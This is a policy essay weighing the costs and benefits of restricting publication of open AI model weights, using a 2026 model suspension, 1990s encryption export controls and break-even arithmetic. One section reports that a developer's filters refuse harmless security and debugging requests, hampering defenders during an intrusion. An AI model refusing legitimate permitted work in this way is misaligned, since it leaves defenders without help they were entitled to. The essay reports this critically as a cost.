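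Anthropic's peak share is also a poor starting point, because many people were trying a new model that week. Its share a week earlier was 19.1%, so the loss from that level was only 1.5 percentage points. Overall traffic grew during June, and Anthropic still handled more traffic at the end of the month than before it released Fable 5.

Hindustan Times reports a larger shift among OpenRouter customers, who used leading American and Chinese models about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, which would give Chinese models about 64% of the June total. But the five Chinese developers already had a 67% share in the week of 2–8 June, before the order, so the suspension can't explain most of the change.

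The test could easily miss a real cost. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses depended on it, and customers could fall back on another Anthropic model. A company that decides to rely less on American suppliers may take a year to switch, and it may not use OpenRouter. The June figures are evidence against a large, sudden shift to Chinese models, but they are weak evidence about whether customers lost trust.

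The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Both measures hurt companies that sell closed models. A restriction on publishing weights would leave those companies' services running and might bring them customers. It would do similar damage to America's reputation as a supplier only if foreign customers saw it as a sign that the government might cut them off too.

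### The July letter on open weights

The industry letter of 24 July 2026 concerned a different policy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) says the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese developers' software a year earlier. The letter doesn't mention China, and its signatories ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models in general.

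Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) describes many of the costs above. Its signatories say that without open weights, start-ups and universities would have to pay frontier prices for ordinary tasks, and customers could become locked into one supplier. They concede that a developer can't control weights after release. They don't estimate what a restriction would cost.

Many of the first 25 signatories had a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, and Hugging Face hosts the files. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. But Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined within days, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. They also publish some weights themselves, so they may have expected to lose more than they gained from a ban on open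 models.

Willison thinks the signatories had good reason to worry about a ban after what the government did to Fable 5. The two disputes may therefore share a cause, but the letter isn't evidence of what the June order cost. The proposals against Chinese models would also affect different people from a limit on publication, because they would hurt American businesses that use those models. Banning American publication would push more businesses towards Chinese models. A government that did both would leave its businesses with closed models and whatever weaker open ones it still allowed.

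### Defenders who need a model that won't refuse

Defenders also lose help when closed models refuse legitimate security work. Hugging Face said it turned to GLM-5.2 for this reason during the July 2026 intrusion, according to The News.

Defenders studying an attack have to ask about malicious code, and their questions look much like an attacker's. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it set them to block more of these for Fable 5. To get the June order lifted, it added a new filter that flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often. These filters may be worth having, but they make ordinary defenders' work harder.

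Hugging Face could still have downloaded GLM-5.2 under a limit on publishing American weights, but the limit would make a company in the same position less likely to find an American model as good. If the government had also banned the use of Chinese models, Hugging Face might have had no suitable model at all. This is a single incident, and public accounts leave out how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals and whether a weaker American open model would have been enough.

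Developers can reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance and giving them a model with fewer filters. But defenders have to apply before an attack begins, and the government can withdraw their access. The June order cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5, and the first American organisations were not approved to use it again until 26 June, two weeks later. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including its foreign partners.

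### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had already tried to slow the spread of a technology that foreign companies could also supply. In the early 1990s it treated most strong encryption as a munition. American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Trying every 40-bit key takes $2^{40}$ guesses, about a trillion. Trying every 128-bit key, the length companies could sell at home, takes $2^{88}$ times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used spare computers at his research institutes to find a 40-bit key from the Netscape browser in eight days.

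The controls helped American intelligence agencies continue reading foreign communications. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a 1996 National Research Council report requested by Congress, judged that the controls had helped delay the spread of strong encryption. It recommended relaxing them gradually and keeping some for a while, partly to "buy time" for the agencies to adjust. The modern argument for delay is similar, except that here the delay was meant to help intelligence agencies prepare for an expected loss of capability.

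The committee found that the restrictions also harmed Americans, because many companies preferred to sell one version of a product worldwide and so weakened the version they sold at home. It thought the affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but said the cost in lost business was hard to estimate or even define.

Industry estimates were far higher. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobby group for computer makers, warned in 1995 that American companies could lose $30–60 billion in annual revenue by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated that the economy would lose $35–96 billion over five years. That estimate included slower growth in other industries that needed encryption, so it depended heavily on guesses about how quickly electronic commerce would grow. The committee's figure was a cautious minimum, so the range of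 possible losses is very wide.

In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University and the security company Network Associates surveyed suppliers outside the United States and found 805 encryption products from 35 countries, about 150 more than at the end of 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. The survey showed that foreign buyers had alternatives but, like a count of downloads, did not show how many had switched. In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single review.

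Outsiders can't judge how well the intelligence agencies used the time, because most of the evidence is secret. The government also spent part of the decade promoting products that would keep a spare key for the authorities, and few customers wanted them. Some of the harm outlasted the policy by many years. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys, which by then were cheap to break.

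The comparison between encryption and model weights is weakest on foreign supply. A competent programmer abroad could build strong encryption from published research, but matching a frontier model takes thousands of chips and months of training. Restricting weights can therefore delay foreign access where controls on encryption software often could not. The benefits also differ, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a capable model can help attackers as much as defenders.

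The costs of restricting model weights may be harder to contain than the costs of restricting encryption were. In 1996, a company could legally sell strong encryption at home and a weaker version abroad, though many didn't. Weights on a public website are available everywhere, so a government that wants to keep them from foreigners has to keep them from its own citizens too.

### Would a narrow rule be cheap?

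A government can avoid many of these costs by restricting only models that are ahead of the best foreign open-weight model. It has little reason to restrict weaker ones, since withholding them would not delay anyone's access to their capabilities. Developers could still publish small models, along with larger ones such as Meta's Muse Glimmer that foreign developers had already matched. In 2026 the rule would have affected very few releases.

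A restriction hurts domestic firms beyond the releases it blocks, because developers choosing a model also consider whether later versions will be released. The Manhattan Institute argues that irregular releases by American companies are a chief reason developers choose Chinese models, since nobody can count on a successor to an American one. A start-up that spends months adapting a model wants to know that a better version will follow. Low prices probably explain more of the Chinese lead, as the institute says elsewhere in its report, but unreliable supply would discourage customers even if prices were equal.

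A rule that ties American releases to the foreign frontier makes them harder to predict. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and expects a Chinese developer to release an equally capable one in May, so it promises customers the weights that month. If the Chinese developer doesn't release its model until September, the American company has to wait until then. It would have to wait even longer if Beijing refused the Chinese developer an export licence. American chip controls would add to the delay, since anything that slows Chinese releases also postpones American ones.

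The rule would also stop American companies from ever publishing the best open model first. Lambert and Brand observe that a small lead in performance can bring a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open model usually pick the best one. But they also found that some American models did very well without that lead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads that the researchers count as a success for models of their size. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short of that standard. American companies can therefore attract users without leading, though it is unclear whether they still could if the law prevented them from ever leading.

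The Manhattan Institute proposes a different bargain, in which American developers would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security and on preventing distillation. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. The Institute wants these models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, so a narrow restriction would withhold them.

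The government can pursue both policies if it assesses dangerous skills separately from a model's other abilities. A company could then publish a model that leads in translation or document analysis but adds nothing to what attackers can already do. Coding models are harder to handle this way, because a model that is good at repairing software is often good at breaking it. Removing the hacking skill before release may not help for long, since anyone who downloads the model can train it further and may restore the skill, much as Z.ai used further training to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

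Clear procedures would reduce the burden on domestic firms without changing which models the rule covers. The government could publish its tests, name the foreign model it uses for comparison and promise a decision within 30 days. A fixed limit on how long a release can be delayed would help even more. Without that limit, a start-up that needs a model in January can't know when the American model will be available, but it can download a Chinese model the same day.

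## When do the benefits exceed the costs?

A restriction on publishing weights does more good than harm if it delays a dangerous capability, defenders use the delay, and the restriction ends soon after a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model. A restriction that causes no delay is never worthwhile. For most of 2026, an American restriction would have caused almost no delay, so the strongest argument is for a rule that takes effect only when a domestic company is about to publish a dangerous model that no foreign open-weight model can match.

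### The break-even cost

In the invented example, attackers with public weights cause $h = 100$ units of harm a month, and defenders remove a share $r = 0.8$ of it over $L = 24$ months. A five-month delay saves 458 units if defenders use the time and 100 if they don't. Now suppose the restriction costs the country $c$ units a month in lost business, slower research and compliance work. If the rule runs for $T$ months and saves $S$ units of harm, it pays when

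$$c < \frac{S}{T}$$

| Case | Harm saved | Months the rule runs | Break-even monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-month delay, time used | 458 | 5 | 92 |
| Five-month delay, time not used | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Nine-month delay, time used | 765 | 9 | 85 |
| Nine-month delay, time not used | 180 | 9 | 20 |
| Five-month delay, time used, rule runs on | 458 | 12 | 38 |
| No delay | 0 | Any | 0 |

The nine-month delay breaks even at a lower monthly cost than the five-month delay because defenders have already removed some of the harm by the later months, so each extra month prevents less. But at a cost of 50 units a month, the nine-month delay still has the larger net gain, at 315 units compared with 208.

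If nobody prepares during the delay, its length doesn't affect the break-even point, because each month of delay removes only one month of harm at the final rate of 20.

In the twelve-month case, a foreign model reaches parity after five months, but the rule stays in force for another seven. During those seven months the rule saves nothing, and domestic firms keep paying for it. If defenders had also made no use of the first five months, the rule would have to cost less than about 8 a month to be worthwhile.

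The break-even point depends heavily on the share of harm that defenders can remove. If that share is 20% instead of 80%, a five-month delay breaks even at 98 a month with preparation and at 80 without. A restriction is therefore easiest to justify where defences work badly, as they may against engineered pandemics, even though most of the danger remains when the restriction ends.

A steady monthly cost is a simplification, since a publisher may lose much of its benefit as soon as the government holds the model back. If the restriction immediately costs 150 units, the benefits of the five-month delay exceed its costs only if the additional monthly cost is below 62 units. The benefits of an idle delay can't exceed its costs, whatever the monthly cost.

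Nobody knows the real values. The harm $h$ covers only what attackers couldn't do without these particular weights, and ten weeks after the release of GLM-5.3 no public report had attributed an attack to the model. For a pandemic, $h$ is a small probability multiplied by a very large loss. If public weights raised the monthly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 100,000, the expected harm would be \$10 million a month, but an estimate of that probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The cost $c$ is hardly better known, since estimates for encryption controls in the 1990s differed by tens of billions of dollars.

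The comparison requires only the ratio of the restriction's cost to the harm, though. In the example, a five-month restriction that costs less than a fifth of the harm is worthwhile even if defenders do nothing. If it costs more than 92% of the harm, it isn't worthwhile, even if defenders do everything they can. Between those limits, the result depends on how well defenders use the time.

### When the frontier keeps moving

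The example covers one capability, but a standing rule would apply to a series of them. Suppose domestic companies are ready to publish a new dangerous capability every $m$ months, and foreign open weights match each one five months later. The rule delays each capability, and each delay is worth 458 units with full preparation. If the rule costs $c$ per month, the break-even value of $c$ is $458/m$.

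With one new capability a year, the figure is 38 a month, because the rule holds nothing back for seven months out of every twelve. It is 76 with one every six months and 153 with one every three months. At three months the delays overlap, so the rule holds back more than one capability for each month of cost.

The last figure is too optimistic, because defenders who need 24 months for each capability would soon be working on eight at once. If they worked at only half speed during each delay, the restriction would save 290 units instead of 458, and the break-even cost would be 97. Faster progress still makes the restriction more valuable, but by much less when defenders are overstretched.

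If developers everywhere double their pace, a foreign model that is five months behind trails by twice as much ability. Attackers who rely on that model lack more of the latest capabilities, but defenders have the same five months to prepare for a larger jump.

These figures assume that a domestic company would otherwise have published first every time. If that is true of only one capability in ten, and a new one appears every six months, the rule delays a release once in five years and breaks even at an average cost of about 8 units a month. The rule could still be worthwhile if it costs very little when it isn't delaying anything. If it costs 2 units in each of those months, it breaks even at about 70 units a month during the five months when it delays a release.

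### What kind of rule follows

A restriction should cover only capabilities that are dangerous and better than those of the best foreign open-weight model. Restricting anything else adds costs without a benefit, because it either doesn't delay access or delays access to something harmless. The restriction should end when a foreign open-weight model catches up, because it then no longer delays access.

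A funded defensive programme deserves almost as much attention as the restriction. In the example, using the five months is worth 358 units, so a government should be willing to pay up to that much to bring the defensive work forward. The law could require companies to withhold models only once the government has paid for the defences that justify withholding them.

Defenders also need the model. The industry letter on open weights (copy from Microsoft, 2026) argues that they need "access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect and simulate attacks, and gives this as a reason not to prohibit open weights. It is at least as good a reason to give defenders early access under any restriction. If lack of access halved defenders' speed, the break-even cost would fall from 92 to 58.

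A rule that ends only at parity might never end, because foreign developers could stop publishing. It therefore needs a final date as well. After $t$ months of preparation, one more month of delay saves $h(1 - rt/L)$, which shrinks as defences improve. The restriction should stop when that falls below the monthly cost, at

$$t^* = \frac{L}{r}\left(1 - \frac{c}{h}\right)$$

At a cost of 50 a month this is 15 months, and at 80 it is six. If the cost is below 20, the formula gives no reason to stop before parity, because adaptation never removes the last 20 units of harm. A government can't calculate the date without knowing $h$ and $c$, but it can choose a date in advance and publish it.

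### The foreign-availability test

American law already has a procedure for dropping an export control when foreign suppliers offer the same item. Congress wrote in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (U.S. Code, 2021) that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective. The act requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing whether a foreign item is good enough and plentiful enough to make a control ineffective.

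BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, known as Part 768 of the export regulations, sets four conditions:

- the item comes from a source outside US jurisdiction;
- the country in question can actually get it;
- its quality is comparable to that of the controlled item;
- there is enough of it to defeat the purpose of the control.

When a foreign model's weights are published, usually only its quality would be in dispute. The criteria for quality in Part 768 are function, performance and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. If the control were meant to limit hacking, the foreign model would have to match the domestic one at hacking, regardless of its scores on general tests.

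A company or a technical advisory committee can request a foreign availability assessment by submitting evidence, or the Secretary of Commerce can start one without a request. According to BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*, the Bureau returns a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Otherwise it consults other departments and the intelligence agencies and makes a recommendation, and the Secretary decides. On a company's claim, the Secretary has four months to decide and five to publish the result. A committee's claim has a 90-day limit, and a review that the Secretary starts has none. These periods begin only when the Bureau accepts that the evidence justifies an assessment.

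The procedure has worked at least once, though slowly. On 16 July 2014 a semiconductor trade association claimed that China already made a controlled type of chip-etching machine. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2015), the Bureau opened its assessment on 8 September and visited a Chinese manufacturer and a factory that used one of the machines. On 9 February 2015 it published its finding that the machines were available. A rule published in the Federal Register (2015) on 21 May made them eligible for a licence exception, ten months after the claim.

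If an AI model reached parity after five months and officials took seven more to confirm it, the restriction would last twelve months, and the break-even cost would fall to 38.

Part 768 would need changes to serve as the expiry rule. It covers only controls imposed for national security, and BIS imposed the January 2025 control on closed model weights for "regional stability". A limit on publication would also need a separate legal basis because, according to the National Law Review, published software and technology fall outside the export regulations. Congress could copy the four conditions into a new law.

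Restrictions on model weights should not include the presidential override in Part 768, which lets the President keep a control for six months despite foreign availability, and for up to twelve more if he certifies that talks with the supplying country are making progress. Talks might persuade a government to stop exporting machines, but they can't remove a published model from the internet. Keeping a restriction for those eighteen extra months would cut the break-even cost of a well-used five-month delay to about 20.

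### Who would judge parity, and how fast?

The 2025 rule exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, and it had a faster way to decide which models qualified. BIS left the comparison to the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) and the Department of Energy. Developers could classify their own models using official guidance or ask for a technical opinion, according to the National Law Review, so nobody had to file a petition for each model. But the rule compared models by the amount of computing used to train them, which is a poor measure of a particular skill, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed.

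CAISI is the obvious judge in the United States, since it already compares open and closed models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an opinion article by a former State Department official, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The article cites a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026 as proof that American and British testers can publish within days. It estimates that \$60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI.

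With a five-month delay that defenders use fully, the speed of the decision matters this much:

| Time from parity to the end of the rule | Precedent | Break-even monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One week | CAISI's test of DeepSeek-R1 | 88 |
| 20 days | CAISI's published judgment on GLM-5.3 | 81 |
| Five months | Legal deadline for a company's claim | 46 |
| Seven months | Finding on etching machines | 38 |
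| Ten months | Rule on etching machines | 31 |

Testing is therefore fast enough, and the legal steps after it are the problem. A law could set a deadline of, say, 30 days from the foreign release and let the restriction lapse if CAISI misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a similar proposal for testing before release, which would let developers ship if CAISI didn't finish in time, would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. Keeping the restriction in place until CAISI finishes has a worse flaw, though, because an understaffed agency could then prolong it simply by not finishing its work.

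The law would also have to define a match before anyone runs the tests. Epoch AI's stricter definition added two months to its estimate of the general lag, so a government could easily claim two more months by choosing a stricter definition after the tests.

In the example, ending the rule a month before true parity gives up about 85 units of protection but saves the monthly cost, $c$. Ending it a month late wastes $c$. If $c$ is 30, ending early loses about 55 units and ending late loses 30, so the judge should lean towards waiting. If $c$ is 60, ending early loses about 25 units and ending late loses 60, so the judge should lean towards release.

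### Alternatives to a restriction

Under tiered release, a developer widens access in steps. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want openness to grow in proportion to demonstrated safety, with AI safety institutes developing the risk thresholds and test methods. The American company Thinking Machines has proposed a voluntary version for its own models. According to SmarterX, it would start with monitored access through an online service and end with full publication of the weights. Customers can use the model during the early steps, which makes the cost lower than under a complete ban and lets the developer see how people misuse the model.

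Tiers based on safety alone would not open just because an equivalent foreign model appears. If the domestic model still fails the safety test, the government keeps withholding it, even though this denies attackers nothing. A parity rule would fix this, but it would let a domestic company publish a model that officials consider unsafe. Some people will find that hard to accept even when an equally dangerous model is already public. Their objection is reasonable if the domestic model is much easier to run on cheap hardware, but then the two models aren't really equal for an attacker.

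The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases of risk-tested open models. Most leading companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would fit its plan, since they must beat Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish and not threaten the companies' intellectual property.

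How much protection that bargain would give up depends on timing. Suppose Chinese open-weight models match a closed American model after six months. If the American company publishes its weights after eight months, attackers gain nothing, but few customers will still want the model. If it publishes after four, customers have a reason to choose it, but attackers get any dangerous skills two months sooner. The plan works best for models that lead in harmless skills, and the risk tests would have to identify those that lead in dangerous ones.

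A government can avoid the cost to publishers by investing in defence instead of restricting weights. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that foreign open models will be available whatever the United States does, and that the main obstacles to biological misuse are practical skill, laboratory access, materials and the screening of DNA orders. A government can strengthen several of these obstacles directly.

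In the example, cutting the adaptation time from 24 months to 12 saves 480 units, slightly more than a well-used five-month delay does. Better defences also protect against foreign models and stolen weights, which a domestic publication rule can't do.

A restriction can still help when defenders have already had five months' warning. A further five-month delay then saves another 375 units, so the benefits exceed the costs if the restriction costs less than 75 units a month. Defence should therefore come first if money or political attention is short, and a restriction makes sense only in addition to defence.

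A milder option is to include open-weight models in the federal review of new models without giving officials the power to stop a release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce the same risks whether or not they plan to publish. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* replies that the 2026 incidents involved closed models, and warns against making Washington "the national software-release office". The warning is fair when applied to reviewing every release, but the incidents are weak evidence about the risk from open weights, because attackers with their own copy of a model don't report what they do.

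Such a review would mainly give officials advance warning of what was going to be released. *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* (Park, 2026) describes 30-day reviews for closed models. If open-weight developers waited as long, attackers would get the models a month later, a delay worth about 98 units with preparation.

### The strongest arguments on each side

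Supporters can argue that a dormant rule would burden developers very little, and that most would never notice it. But if a company decided at short notice to publish a frontier model with a new ability to attack hospitals or build pathogens, the government would already have a lawful way to stop the release while the damage could still be avoided. In fields where defences are weak, even a badly used delay might justify serious drawbacks.

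The usual objection to restrictions is that people can get around them. freedomtomato (2026), a personal blog that opposes unilateral restraint, concedes that imperfect controls can still slow the spread of a technology, and notes that nobody can observe the attacks that didn't happen. But it argues that controls slow attackers only if the attackers can't avoid them. It argues that when the government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, the only people who changed their behaviour were American defenders who had been paying for access.

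This is a strong argument against restricting capabilities that foreign developers have already released openly. It is weaker against a rule that covers only capabilities they have not yet released, because attackers could not get those from an open model until a foreign one arrived.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede domestic open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI. A broad ban would damage that leadership more than a narrow rule would, but even a narrow rule could prevent an American company from taking a clear lead in open coding models.

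The best argument against a restriction is that the government may implement it badly, even if the arithmetic is right. The benefits exceed the costs only if officials recognise a dangerous model before release, fund defences quickly, share access and give up their power on time. In the example, failing to prepare cuts the break-even cost by more than three quarters, and keeping the restriction seven months too long cuts it by more than half. A government that has neglected vulnerable infrastructure for years may still do some of this badly after it gains a new power over publishers.

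### When a temporary rule stays

Officials have reasons to keep a restriction after it has stopped working. If they lift it and an attack follows, people may blame them even if the attacker used a foreign model. If they keep it, start-ups and researchers lose out, but they can't easily prove what they would have achieved.

Governments can also suspend a rule that would lift controls when comparable products are available abroad. When the U.S. government moved encryption products from the munitions list to the ordinary export regime in 1996, an executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code exempted them from the foreign-availability provisions. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products but didn't have to. The controls stayed in place for several more years.

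Informal rules can also become binding in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the federal framework for testing frontier models is voluntary in name only. That framework doesn't cover open weights, but a request to delay publishing them could become compulsory in the same way, and it would have no legal end date that anyone could enforce.

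In the safest design, the restriction ends unless the government renews it. Each order would name one model and one dangerous capability, and would lapse at parity or on a fixed date, whichever came first. To extend the restriction, the government would have to issue a new order, publish new test results and report how defenders had used the time. Companies could go to court if it skipped any of these steps. Congress could still repeal these limits, but only openly. A rule that delayed one capability by five months but stayed in force for three years would have to cost less than 13 units a month to break even, however well defenders had used the delay.
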